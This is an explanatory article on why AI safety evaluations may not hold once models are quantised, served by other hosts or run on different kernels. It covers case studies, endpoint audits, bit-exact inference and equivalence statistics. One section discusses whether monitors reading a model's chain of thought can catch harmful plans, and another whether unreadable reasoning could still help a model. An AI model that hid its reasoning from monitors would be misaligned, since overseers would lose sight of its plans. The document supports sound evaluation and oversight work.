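Numerical differences very probably caused this, making it the clearest public case of a behavioural test failing to transfer between number formats. It is surprising because the refusal studies described earlier found that converting weights to 8 bits usually changes little. A commenter on *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* suggested that quantisation undid the extra training, as it may do in models trained to forget dangerous knowledge. If training moves a weight from 0.300 to 0.302, for example, the 8-bit grid worked out earlier, with steps of 0.007, erases the change because both values round to 0.301.

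This explanation is incomplete, because other weights that move by 0.002 will cross a rounding boundary and jump by the full 0.007. If the weights lie at random positions on the grid, about two in seven will cross, so quantisation would preserve the average change from training but add a lot of noise. The commenter wanted to see how far the weights had moved, which would be a good test of the explanation.

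Another suggestion in the same discussion was that DeepSeek trained R1 in FP8, so quantising might return the model to something like its original state. This could matter for the full-size R1, but Rager and colleagues tested a version built on a Llama model.

Extra refusals are usually the safer kind of error, but here they were the fault Perplexity had tried to remove. If a developer trains a dangerous behaviour out of a model, tests the model in 16 bits and serves it in 8, that behaviour could also return without the tests detecting it.

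### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to three bugs that overlapped in time.

The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. Nothing in the company's account suggests that rounding was involved.

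On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some TPU servers, which occasionally made Claude give a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the text. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The company blames an optimisation meant to improve performance but doesn't explain how it produced the wrong probabilities, so it's unclear whether numerics played a part. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

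The remaining bug began with a mismatch in precision. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Claude computes token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works in FP32, and Google's XLA compiler by default may run some operations in FP32 to save time. Two operations that should have selected the same most probable token ran at different precisions and selected different ones.

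In a simplified example of how this happens, the most likely token has a probability of 0.4012, which BF16 rounds to 0.4004. One operation computes the highest probability in FP32 and gets 0.4012. Another keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least 0.4012, so it drops every token, including the most likely one.

In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code, believing this fixed the underlying problem, and removed its earlier workaround. The removal exposed a worse fault in a fast routine for finding the most probable tokens. The routine was supposed to be inexact only for the least probable tokens, but it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code worked correctly on a CPU, but on the TPU the fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the routine, and even on whether debugging tools were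 on.

This compiler bug could remove the most probable token altogether, whereas rounding changes probabilities only slightly. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company replaced the fast routine with an exact one and moved some more operations to FP32. The precision mismatch explains the December 2024 fault, but the fault users encountered in August 2025 came from the compiler bug, which came to light during the repair of the mismatch.

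Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial on a small share of traffic, but these checks missed the problems. Anthropic says one reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer may miss a bad token. The company describes a loss of quality and does not report any change in refusals, but a safety test scored the same way could miss a similar fault.

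### A detector that stopped detecting

*TensorRT 10.14 silently produces wrong detection scores for D-FINE (DETR-style) models* (2026), a user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, reports that an object-detection model worked under version 10.8 of the company's TensorRT compiler but failed under 10.14 with the same model file, images, GPU and driver. The table shows how many objects each build found with a confidence of at least 0.45. A run on a CPU in FP32 found 12 in the single image and 215 in the set of 16.

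| Build | One image, version 10.8 | One image, version 10.14 | 16 images, version 10.8 | 16 images, version 10.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 with TF32 off | 12 | 11 | 215 | 175 |
| Default, with TF32 on | 12 | 0 | 215 | 4 |
| FP16 | 12 | 0 | 214 | 7 |

The highest confidence score in the single image fell from 0.92 to 0.31 in the default build. TensorRT gave no error or warning, and its test tool printed "PASSED" each time.

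Lower precision alone can't be the cause, because version 10.8 used the same formats and lost almost nothing. Turning TF32 off in version 10.14 helped a great deal but left 40 of the 215 objects undetected. The user also found that settings with no obvious connection to accuracy changed the results. With a larger model and TF32 off, raising the memory limit cut the detections in one video clip from 23 to none. The user suspected the choice of kernels, because TensorRT may choose different ones when it has more memory. In FP16, the larger model returned "not a number" for every score and coordinate, which is plainly a defect.

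The user had also upgraded two other NVIDIA libraries and the operating system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of TensorRT. According to a later note in the thread, a package with version 10.16 works. The problem was numerical in the broad sense, since the software routines changed and the model didn't, but the most likely cause is a faulty kernel. Running one familiar image through the new build would have revealed the problem immediately.

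### Unreadable reasoning that depended on the host

Some researchers hope to catch a reasoning model planning something harmful by reading its chain of thought, which works only if people can understand it. In 2025, Arun Jose reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that people sometimes can't understand the text. For one of the models, DeepSeek's R1, parts of the reasoning were close to a random string of words and word fragments, followed by an answer.

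In the experiment at issue, Jose gave R1 the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, without the multiple-choice options. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o graded how hard the reasoning was to read, with higher scores for harder text. Jose sent the requests through OpenRouter, which passes them on to hosting companies. They all went to one host, Targon, whose endpoint was labeled FP8.

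A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist doubted the result before running anything. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1's reasoning was fluent even when it was long, but badly configured servers could make the model produce "token soup" in both its reasoning and its answers. If that was the cause, the gibberish would vary from host to host. Jose remembered that it did, but that the hosts with readable reasoning were the ones that listed a quantised R1. After excluding those hosts, Jose found unreadable reasoning fairly consistently, which suggested that the gibberish came from R1 itself rather than from badly configured servers.

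nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran Jose's code again in April 2026. Targon no longer offered R1 on OpenRouter, and only Novita and Azure did. Azure's responses often had no final answer, apparently because the model ran out of room while still reasoning, so nostalgebraist repeated the run with Novita alone. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, Novita also served R1 in FP8.

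| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (nostalgebraist's data) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Standard deviation | 2.14 | 0.76 |
| Scores of 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Scores of 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No response from Novita scored above 5. GPT-4o labeled the three that scored 5 "moderately legible" and listed problems such as repetition and complicated chemical names. The paper reported 29.4% of R1's scores in the top band, while the table shows 20.3%. nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce the paper's percentages from any of the runs Jose had shared, but both figures are well above zero.

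We can't tell from readability alone which host was at fault. Jose had noticed that a low temperature also makes R1's reasoning more readable, so a host that ignored the requested temperature could produce readable text from an incorrect setup. nostalgebraist therefore compared the answers and found that Novita's share of incorrect ones was 11.5 percentage points lower. With 300 answers from each host, sampling error would explain a difference of only about 8 points. Novita's share of fully correct answers was 3.9 points higher, which could easily be chance.

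nostalgebraist also looked at the questions on which Targon's reasoning had been least readable, with an average score of 7 or more. Targon got 78% of those answers wrong and Novita 48%. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. It selects questions partly because Targon had bad runs on them, and a second set of runs at Targon would probably have gone better too. The comparison over all 100 questions doesn't have that flaw, and it still favours Novita.

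DeepSeek had stopped offering R1 through its own service, so there was no authoritative copy to compare with. But the gibberish varied with the host, as nostalgebraist had predicted, and came with more wrong answers. Another reader in the discussion of *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* had also struggled to reproduce the R1 results. A fault at Targon is therefore by far the most likely explanation.

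Jose accepted this, writing that "my results were contaminated by bad inference setups" and that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose added that GPT-4o had scored some readable but hard-to-follow reasoning too highly, though this seemed a smaller problem.

Jose and nostalgebraist still disagreed about how much the wrong answers proved. Jose pointed out that unreadable reasoning might still help a model, even if readable reasoning would help it more, which would worry anyone who relies on monitoring. In an earlier test with 100 answers to each of 100 questions, Jose had found little overall relation between legibility and correctness. nostalgebraist replied that the claim was only that gibberish did worse than readable reasoning would have. One could test whether gibberish helps at all by stopping the model where the text becomes unreadable and making it answer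 from there, but nostalgebraist hadn't tried this.

Jose concluded that running ability tests on several hosts would have been better than trusting OpenRouter's labels. The labels were a poor guide, since two endpoints that apparently both used FP8 behaved very differently. Nor does an FP8 label imply a departure from the original model, because DeepSeek trained R1 in FP8. But an ordinary ability test might also have missed the fault. Targon's share of correct answers was less than 4 percentage points below Novita's, although a fifth of Targon's reasoning was close to gibberish.

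Nobody established what was wrong at Targon. It could have been a faulty kernel, a badly quantised cache, the wrong sampling settings or something else. The two runs were also about six months apart. The case shows that a hosting setup can create a finding about AI safety, but not that rounding was the cause. It also doesn't mean that every model's reasoning is readable. nostalgebraist describes the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 as drifting into very strange language, and Jose thought, without being sure, that the paper's results for Qwen models depended less on the host.

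### Comparing an endpoint with the original weights

An auditor who has a model's weights can run them and check whether a hosted endpoint gives the same kinds of answers. Individual answers vary because of random sampling, so the auditor has to compare distributions. One common measure is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

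Here x and x′ are answers from the original weights, y and y′ are answers from the endpoint, and k measures how similar two texts are. If the endpoint matches the original, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, and D is zero.

Suppose the only possible answers are a refusal and a compliance, and k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. If the original refuses 95% of the time and the endpoint 90%, D is 0.905 + 0.820 − 1.720 = 0.005, out of a maximum of 2. The auditor can test whether such a value could be due to chance by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and counting how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much. Real answers are rarely identical, so a practical test uses a k that also counts partial overlap.

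In summer 2024, researchers applied a test of this kind to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. This is the closest the evidence comes to a rate, but it covers one family of models more than two years ago. The test also can't show why the endpoints differed, because a changed template or sampling setting shifts the answers just as quantisation does. An endpoint that passes may still differ from the released weights, because with ten samples per prompt the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting a distortion.

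A dishonest host could try to recognise the auditor's prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2026) proposes a rank test whose queries avoid conspicuous patterns. The auditor scores the endpoint's answer to a prompt and ranks it among answers to the same prompt from a local copy of the genuine model. With 99 local answers, an answer from the genuine model should be equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. If the endpoint's answers cluster near one end over many prompts, it is serving something different.

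Auditors don't need the original weights to check whether an endpoint has changed over time. The Stability Monitor in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) does this by repeatedly sending the same prompts and comparing the new answers with the old ones.

Passing these tests is neither necessary nor sufficient for same-rate transfer. An endpoint can fail because it words its answers differently, even if it refuses just as often. It can also pass when a rare dangerous behaviour has become several times as common, because D, like the KL divergence, is insensitive to changes in rare behaviours.

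*The name is not the model* (2026) reports that one model name led to different safety outcomes depending on which backend handled the request. The cause lay in the software around the weights, so verifying the weights would have missed it. The experiment covered one name on one routing service, with 100 trials. The paper presents the result as proof that this can happen, and does not estimate how often it does.

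### What model developers found at other hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, publishes a test for providers that host its K2 model. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a provider the same prompts that Moonshot used on its own service and compares the resulting tool calls, which are structured requests a model makes to run other programs.

A contributor to vLLM tried the test on that program and describes the result in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 valid tool calls in 4,000 requests. K2 on vLLM made 218. A fall of more than 80% might suggest badly damaged weights, but the causes were all in the text processing:

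- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so K2 often just continued the user's text.
- It converted empty messages into a form that K2's template couldn't handle, which put stray characters in the prompt.
- Its parser rejected tool calls whose identifiers had a slightly unusual format.

After repairs to the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls were still invalid, some because K2 called tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot's service has a filter that blocks such calls while the model is generating output, but vLLM had no equivalent. Someone who tested K2 through Moonshot's service would therefore have measured the filter along with the model.

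Users also reported odd benchmark scores for a later Moonshot model, K2 Thinking. In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company says incorrect sampling settings explained a significant share of them. It began enforcing a temperature of 1.0 on its own service but still found widespread differences between that service and other hosts. Its newer set of six checks includes a mathematics test with answers of up to 98,304 tokens, because short tests can miss cache bugs and damage from quantisation. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

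Epoch AI, a research group that runs independent benchmarks, found that the choice of host was the largest source of variation in its results for open models. It ran several of these models on GPQA Diamond, four times per host. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and some allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. For one model, the requested level of reasoning effort didn't reach Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, so all three levels gave the same performance. When a busy host rejected a request, Epoch AI counted it as a wrong answer, which lowered some hosts' scores for reasons unrelated to the model.

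Almost none of these causes involves rounding. Rounding could still be important, because a truncated answer or a missing marker is much easier to recognise than a slightly worse kernel, which shows up only as slightly worse results. Epoch AI mentions that splitting a model across GPUs differently has a small but measurable effect.

### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, launched a regular comparison of hosts on 4 August 2026. It runs the official weights on its own servers, following the developer's instructions, and scores each host as a percentage of that reference result. The score combines equally weighted tests of tool calling, difficult academic questions and recall from long documents.

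At launch, the GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest output limits scored half the reference or less on the academic questions, because they cut the model off before it finished reasoning. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, some hosts scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference. The company attributes the differences to how hosts read and format the calls. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

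Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives later figures for 15 hosts. Ten scored between 97% and 104% of the reference, three between 90% and 93%, Together AI 81%, and Google Vertex 78%. Most hosts came close to the reference, but a researcher who picked one without checking could have recorded a score about a fifth below it.

Artificial Analysis counts a host as matching if the reference falls within the 95% confidence interval, according to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*. A match means only that the test found no difference. The tool-calling test has only three runs, so the usual formula gives a wide interval. If a score near 37% varied by one point between runs, the interval would extend about 2.5 points either way, or nearly 7% of the score.

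Artificial Analysis lists quantisation as one reason a host might do badly on the academic questions, but the index can't separate its effect from those of the other causes. The reference models often use low-precision formats too. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with part of its weights in a 4-bit format, and the reference for GLM-5.3 uses FP8 for the weights and the KV cache. For models like these, there may be no 16-bit original to use as the standard, and a host that lists "4-bit" may be serving exactly what the developer released.

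The index measures only ability, so a host could score 100% and still refuse fewer harmful requests than the reference. On 1 December 2026, the company launched a separate Safety Index, which scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Running those tests on every host would show whether its refusals differ from the reference's.

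## Ways to make an evaluation hold for the system that runs

The surest way to make an evaluation result hold in deployment is to have the laboratory and deployed systems compute exactly the same numbers. If every logit is identical, every answer is identical, provided the prompt template and sampling settings also match. Refusal rates are then the same, and any input that would pass in the laboratory also passes in deployment, so identical arithmetic secures all three strengths of transfer. But it is slow, and it can't make a quantised model behave like its original.

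### Exact repetition on one kind of chip

Batch-invariant kernels split a sum the same way at every batch size, while ordinary kernels change the split as the batch grows. For attention, Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number. With 1,000 stored tokens, its kernel always uses three pieces of 256 and one of 232. An ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and fewer, larger pieces on a busy one.

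The kernel can then no longer use the fastest split. In a Thinking Machines test, a job that took 26 seconds on ordinary vLLM took 42 seconds in this mode, 62% longer. LMSYS built a similar mode into SGLang, another inference program, and measured slowdowns of 24 to 55%, with an average of 34% for two of its three attention routines. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The mode also works with random sampling, because SGLang derives the random numbers from each request's seed.

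Larger models can lose more throughput. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode on three large models and found that it cut throughput by up to 74%, so at worst the same work took almost four times as long. But *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites DeepSeek's claim that its own batch-invariant kernels add very little overhead. The slowdown apparently depends on how much work has gone into the kernels.

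One request that needs exactly repeatable output can slow down all the others in its batch. In a test from *LLM-42* (2026), only one of 11 requests needed repeatable output, but the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. LLM-42 instead generates text with the fast kernels, regularly checks that request's tokens with a fixed-order computation, and rolls back if the results differ.

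Zhao and colleagues' method, CoRun, is a faster way than batch-invariant kernels to keep a request's result from changing with the batch size. Most fast kernels give a request the same result anywhere in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each prompt on its own, then fills the batch with dummy requests up to a fixed size, such as 256. In one test with 32 requests, producing the next token for each took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun. The dummy requests waste computation when traffic is light, so the method suits large offline evaluations better than a chat service with few requests.

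A laboratory that evaluates with CoRun and serves with ordinary kernels gets repeatable test scores, but the deployed system still computes different results. For the results to match, evaluation and deployment have to use the same scheme, type of chip, number of chips, software version and number format. *BlockLock* (2026), a related scheme, treats each GPU type as a separate deployment with its own guarantee.

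### Exact repetition across chips

Computing in FP32 makes differences between chips much smaller, but according to Yuan and colleagues it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged in their tests.

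Cooper and colleagues compared LayerCast with their own method, ReproFuse, on NVIDIA's A100, L40S and H100 chips. The table shows some of their results, measured as the share of problems on which greedy decoding produced different text on at least two of the chips.

| Model and test | Plain BF16 | LayerCast | ReproFuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH500 | 93.0% | 0.40% | 0 |
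| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPQA Diamond | 100% | 0.51% | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 70.8% | 0.23% | 0.08% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPQA Diamond | 30.8% | 0 | 0 |

LayerCast leaves a few differences because NVIDIA's library still adds numbers in a different order on each chip. These differences are tiny, but they can change the output when the top two tokens are almost exactly tied. Cooper and colleagues found that the top two logits were within 0.1 of each other at about 1% of tokens, and that this share shrinks roughly in proportion to the gap. Ten times the precision therefore gives about a tenth as many changed tokens, but no level of precision eliminates them entirely.

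Their measurements allow a rough estimate of how often an answer changes. Moving between chips typically shifted the gap by 0.063 in BF16. About 0.63% of tokens have a smaller gap than that, and half of the shifts go in the direction that can change the token, so each token has about a 0.3% chance of changing. A 500-token answer then has a 79% chance of changing. With LayerCast, the typical shift between the A100 and the L40S was 0.000018, and the same calculation gives a 500-token answer about a 1 in 2,200 chance of changing.

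ReproFuse also fixes the order. It uses only the basic fused multiply-add instruction, whose result IEEE 754 fully determines, and avoids the chips' faster matrix units, which round differently from one generation to the next. How it splits a sum depends only on the matrices' dimensions. The three chips gave identical bits on all seven multiplications that Cooper and colleagues tried.

This covers the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, but not attention. The attention routine on the H100 caused the only remaining difference in the 12 combinations of model and test, a single changed token in one mathematics problem. The final answer stayed the same.

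ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, mainly because it reads the weights from memory in 16 bits instead of 32. Because ReproFuse avoids the matrix units, its multiplications still typically took 2.4 times as long as in the chips' TF32 mode when generating text and 5.6 times as long when reading a prompt. Cooper and colleagues tested only NVIDIA chips and regard other makers' hardware as an open problem.

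Integer arithmetic avoids this problem because adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't change the result. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical logits from a language model on ARM and x86-64 processors. But the integer version is a slightly different model from the floating-point one, so a safety result for the floating-point model would not automatically apply to it. In an image model from the same paper, the two versions selected exactly the same pixels, but their logits differed by up to 0.049.

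An operator who can't do any of this can still keep records. Cankaya found that unmodified inference programs gave bit-identical results when the chip model, software versions, number format, kernels, number of chips and batch size all stayed the same. The one exception was a kernel for GPTQ models, which added numbers in whatever order the cores finished, so its results changed between identical runs. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes one number per forward pass. An investigator could then replay a harmful answer exactly, though the log doesn't help predict how the system will behave under untested traffic.

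### Why a quantised model stays different

None of these methods makes a quantised model equal to its original, because quantisation changes the weights themselves. In the earlier 4-bit example, a weight of 0.3 became 0.254. ReproFuse would multiply 0.254 by the same inputs and add the products in the same order on every chip. The 4-bit model would then produce the same answer on every chip, but the 16-bit model could still produce a different one.

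Cankaya ranked the causes of numerical differences from largest to smallest: the number format, the attention routine, the type of chip, and then factors such as batch size and the number of chips. Exact repetition removes the smaller differences but not the largest.

Du and colleagues tried to make a model's answers match across two number formats by recomputing its last layer in FP32 whenever the top two logits were within 0.001 of each other, which happened at about 1% of tokens. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical answers between BF16 and FP16 by 22 to 36 percentage points and added less than 4% to the running time. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 and above. In comparisons with a model running entirely in FP8, the gain was only 1 point, because most of the error came from earlier layers. Recomputing more layers in FP32 didn't help either, and in one test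 it cut agreement from 63% to 44%.

### Testing the format that ships

A developer can instead run the safety evaluation on the quantised weights it intends to release. The result then applies directly to those weights, without any assumption about how quantisation affects refusals. If the developer releases only one format, this takes no more work than testing the original weights.

Two developers of large open models report doing this, at least in part. According to the Hugging Face page for *gpt-oss-120b*, OpenAI did the last stage of the model's training with most of the weights already in a 4-bit format and ran all its evaluations in the same format. The page doesn't list the chip, inference program or KV cache format used in the tests.

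Moonshot's page for its reasoning model, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, likewise reports every benchmark result at INT4, the 4-bit integer format in which the company released the model. It also lists temperatures and token limits. The benchmarks cover reasoning, writing, health questions, web search and programming, but none measures refusal, so the results don't show how safe the 4-bit model is. Moonshot adds that the chat mode on its website uses fewer tools and fewer steps than the benchmark runs did, so users there may not get the published scores even if the weights are identical.

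Testing the released weights removes the largest numerical difference but leaves the smaller ones. The tester can deal with many of those by sending the prompts through the production server, or a copy of it, under realistic traffic. The traffic matters because an idle server processes requests in small batches, which users will rarely get.

A developer that releases both 4-bit and 16-bit weights needs to test the 16-bit weights separately for dangerous capabilities, since the 4-bit version would probably score lower.

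### Showing that two versions behave alike

A small test can easily miss a large difference in safety between two versions of a model. If a developer has tested a model in 16 bits, wants to switch to 8 and repeats only part of the evaluation, finding no statistically significant difference doesn't show that the two versions are equally safe.

A third-party conversion of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations illustrates the problem. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, the page for the converted model, reports that all four of its test scores were within two standard errors of Moonshot's. The last two columns below use the published errors to apply a stricter test, whether the data rule out a change of more than 3 points in either direction.

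| Test | Questions | Change in score | 90% interval for the true change | Larger change ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | −0.6 | −3.6 to +2.4 | No |
| MMMU-Pro (images) | 1,730 | −1.3 | −2.9 to +0.3 | Yes |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 100 | +7.3 | +1.0 to +13.6 | No |
| SciCode (programming) | 288 | −1.8 | −6.6 to +3.0 | No |

The long-document test had only 100 questions, so a 7.3-point rise in the score still counted as a match, and a fall of the same size would have too.

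An equivalence test assumes that the versions differ by at least a margin the tester chooses beforehand, unless the data show otherwise. The tester calculates the 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares the versions equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two tests, one for each direction, each with a 5% risk of error.

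The margin should come from the decision at stake. If a developer would withdraw a model that answered more than 8% of harmful requests, and the 16-bit version answers 5%, the margin is at most 3 points. For a failure rate *p* and a margin *m*, the number of prompts needed for each version is about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%. The 1.282 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of declaring equivalence if the two versions really are the same. With *p* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.03, the formula gives 8.57 × 0.095 / 0.0009, or about 900 prompts.

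Suppose the 16-bit version fails on 45 of 900 prompts. If the 8-bit version fails on 52, the difference is 0.8 points and the interval runs from −1.0 to +2.5, so the equivalence test succeeds. If it fails on 60, the difference is 1.7 points and the interval runs from −0.1 to +3.5. That difference isn't statistically significant, so an evaluator using a conventional comparison would report that nothing had changed. But the equivalence test fails, because an increase of more than 3 points is still plausible.

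A tester who cares only about increases in the failure rate needs to rule out a change in only one direction, which takes about 650 prompts. A tighter margin requires many more prompts, about 8,100 for 1 point instead of 3. The number also depends on the failure rate. Llama 3.2 1B had a safety score of about 63% under vLLM, and at a failure rate of 37%, a margin of 3 points requires about 4,400 prompts. The Banterhearts comparison of inference programs used 468 prompts.

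These numbers also apply separately to each group that matters. If the developer needs assurance for each of eight languages, 900 prompts spread across all of them won't be enough.

### What paired prompts save

The formula above assumes that the two versions answer different prompts. If they answer the same ones, the prompts on which they agree cancel out, and only the disagreements add uncertainty. With *d* for the share of prompts on which the verdicts differ, the requirement becomes

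$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times d}{m^2}$$

Two unrelated sets of answers, each with a 5% failure rate, would disagree 9.5% of the time, so the comparison would again need 900 prompts. Two versions of one model usually agree much more often. In the Banterhearts comparison, vLLM and TGI got different safety verdicts on 4.3% of the answers. At that rate, about 410 prompts are enough. If the developer has kept the original's verdict on each prompt, it only has to run the new version.

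Pairing helps less when the model samples its answers at random, because two answers to the same prompt may differ by chance. It still helps, since some prompts are harder than others for both versions to refuse. Asking the same prompt ten times is a poor substitute for asking ten different prompts, because the answers are not independent.

A faulty scorer, such as the pattern matcher that missed refusals with unusual wording, can invalidate any of these calculations, and more prompts would only make the wrong result look more certain. A person therefore needs to read at least the answers on which the two versions disagree. With 410 prompts, there might be fewer than 20 of these.

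### When there are no failures to count

Tests for rare dangers often produce no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing all *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The earlier limit of 0.3% after 1,000 trials comes from this rule. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

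The rule limits each version's failure rate but barely constrains the ratio between them. If both versions pass 1,000 trials, one could still fail once in a million requests and the other once in 500. The second version would have about a 14% chance of passing all 1,000. Pairing doesn't help, because there are no disagreements to analyse. The versions would easily pass an equivalence test with a margin of 3 percentage points, but the result would be useless because even a 1% failure rate could be unacceptable for the gravest harms.

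For these harms, a tester can look for weakened refusals before they lead to a failure by measuring the probability that the model gives to the first word of a refusal on each prompt. This works even when the model never complies. If that probability falls from 99.99% to 99% after quantisation, compliance may have become much more likely, and counting failures in a small test would not show it. But a model can begin with a refusal and then comply, or begin politely and then refuse, so a fall in this probability is a warning sign rather than a measurement of the failure rate.

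### Quantising with safety in mind

Developers can also try to prevent the loss. The most thorough method is quantisation-aware training, in which the model runs with rounded weights during training. Moonshot used it for Kimi K2 Thinking and describes the result as lossless, with text generation about twice as fast.

Rounding after training can erase a small change, such as the earlier one from 0.300 to 0.302 on a grid with steps of 0.007. Quantisation-aware training keeps a precise copy of each weight for the updates but computes the model's answers with a rounded copy. If an update doesn't change the rounded value, the model's behaviour doesn't improve, so training keeps raising the precise weight. Once that weight passes 0.3045, the rounded value jumps from 0.301 to 0.308 and the change takes effect.

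If safety training happens at this stage, the model learns to refuse with the weights that users will get. This is a good reason to expect refusals to survive, but Moonshot's published evidence that the result is lossless comes from ability tests. The method also requires access to training, so it doesn't help someone who quantises a finished model.

For a finished model, the simplest option is to round the sensitive parts more finely or leave them unrounded, as Xu and colleagues did with the KV cache. One of their repairs helped some models and made another worse, so a developer has to find a repair for each model and confirm that it works.

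Developers could also change the calibration data. Ferrara points out that they choose this text to preserve ability, so nothing in the procedure protects fairness. Adding unbiased answers, along with the refusals that Banterhearts suggested, would take little effort, but it is still unclear whether this works.

A developer could also train the quantised model further until it refuses as reliably as the original. This changes the weights again, so the original model's evaluation becomes even weaker evidence about how the deployed model behaves. The extra training might make the model refuse harmless requests, or restore refusals only for requests that resemble the training examples.

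Another partial remedy, having models reason before they answer, reduced stereotypes in only some models. Ferrara concludes that if regulators required one particular technique, they would protect the users of only some models. A rule about measured results would avoid that problem.

### Rules and the cost of retesting

Ferrara names the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, as examples of rules that increasingly rely on evaluations. Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version the developer tested, and that a certificate that omits the precision may describe a model no user ever interacts with. A rule that refers only to "the model" allows such a certificate. Whether a 4-bit version needs its own evaluation then depends on whether it counts as the same model, a modified one or a new one.

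The article proposes that developers record the precision and configuration of the version they tested, retest quantised versions for bias in open-ended answers, and include open-ended answers in more than one language in any certification test.

The first, recording the configuration, takes almost no effort and would have made several of the problems described earlier much easier to find. The record has to contain more than a bit width, because refusal results differ between 4-bit methods. A good record would start with Cankaya's list of conditions and add the formats of the activations and the KV cache, the prompt template and the sampling settings.

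Retesting costs more, though less than it may seem for tests that a program can score. Hugging Face lists 54 quantised versions of gpt-oss-120b and 13 of Kimi K2 Thinking. Testing all 54 versions of gpt-oss-120b in eight languages, with 410 paired prompts in each, would take about 177,000 answers, fewer than the roughly 322,000 that Prasad and Pal had a panel of AI models judge for a single paper. Cost is a stronger objection for tests that need experts or long tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network.

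Testing only the most compressed version isn't enough, because Kharinaev and colleagues found that a version with more bits isn't always safer.

When only the developer serves a model, the main obstacle is that the developer may be unwilling to run the tests. It knows which number formats it uses, can test them before launch, and can repeat a small paired test whenever it changes the weights, kernels or chips.

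Evaluations of open-weight models are harder to keep valid, because other people quantise the weights after release. The developer can't test versions that don't exist yet, and many users convert a model on their own computers without publishing the result. A duty to test every version would fall either on the developer, who has no control over those versions, or on hobbyists, who may not have the means.

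A more practical duty would be for the developer to test a few popular methods before release and publish the results with the prompts and the original's verdicts. Anyone who later makes another version could then run the paired test, and sites that host models could display the result. The developer would need to hold some prompts back, because people could tune a model to pass the published ones.

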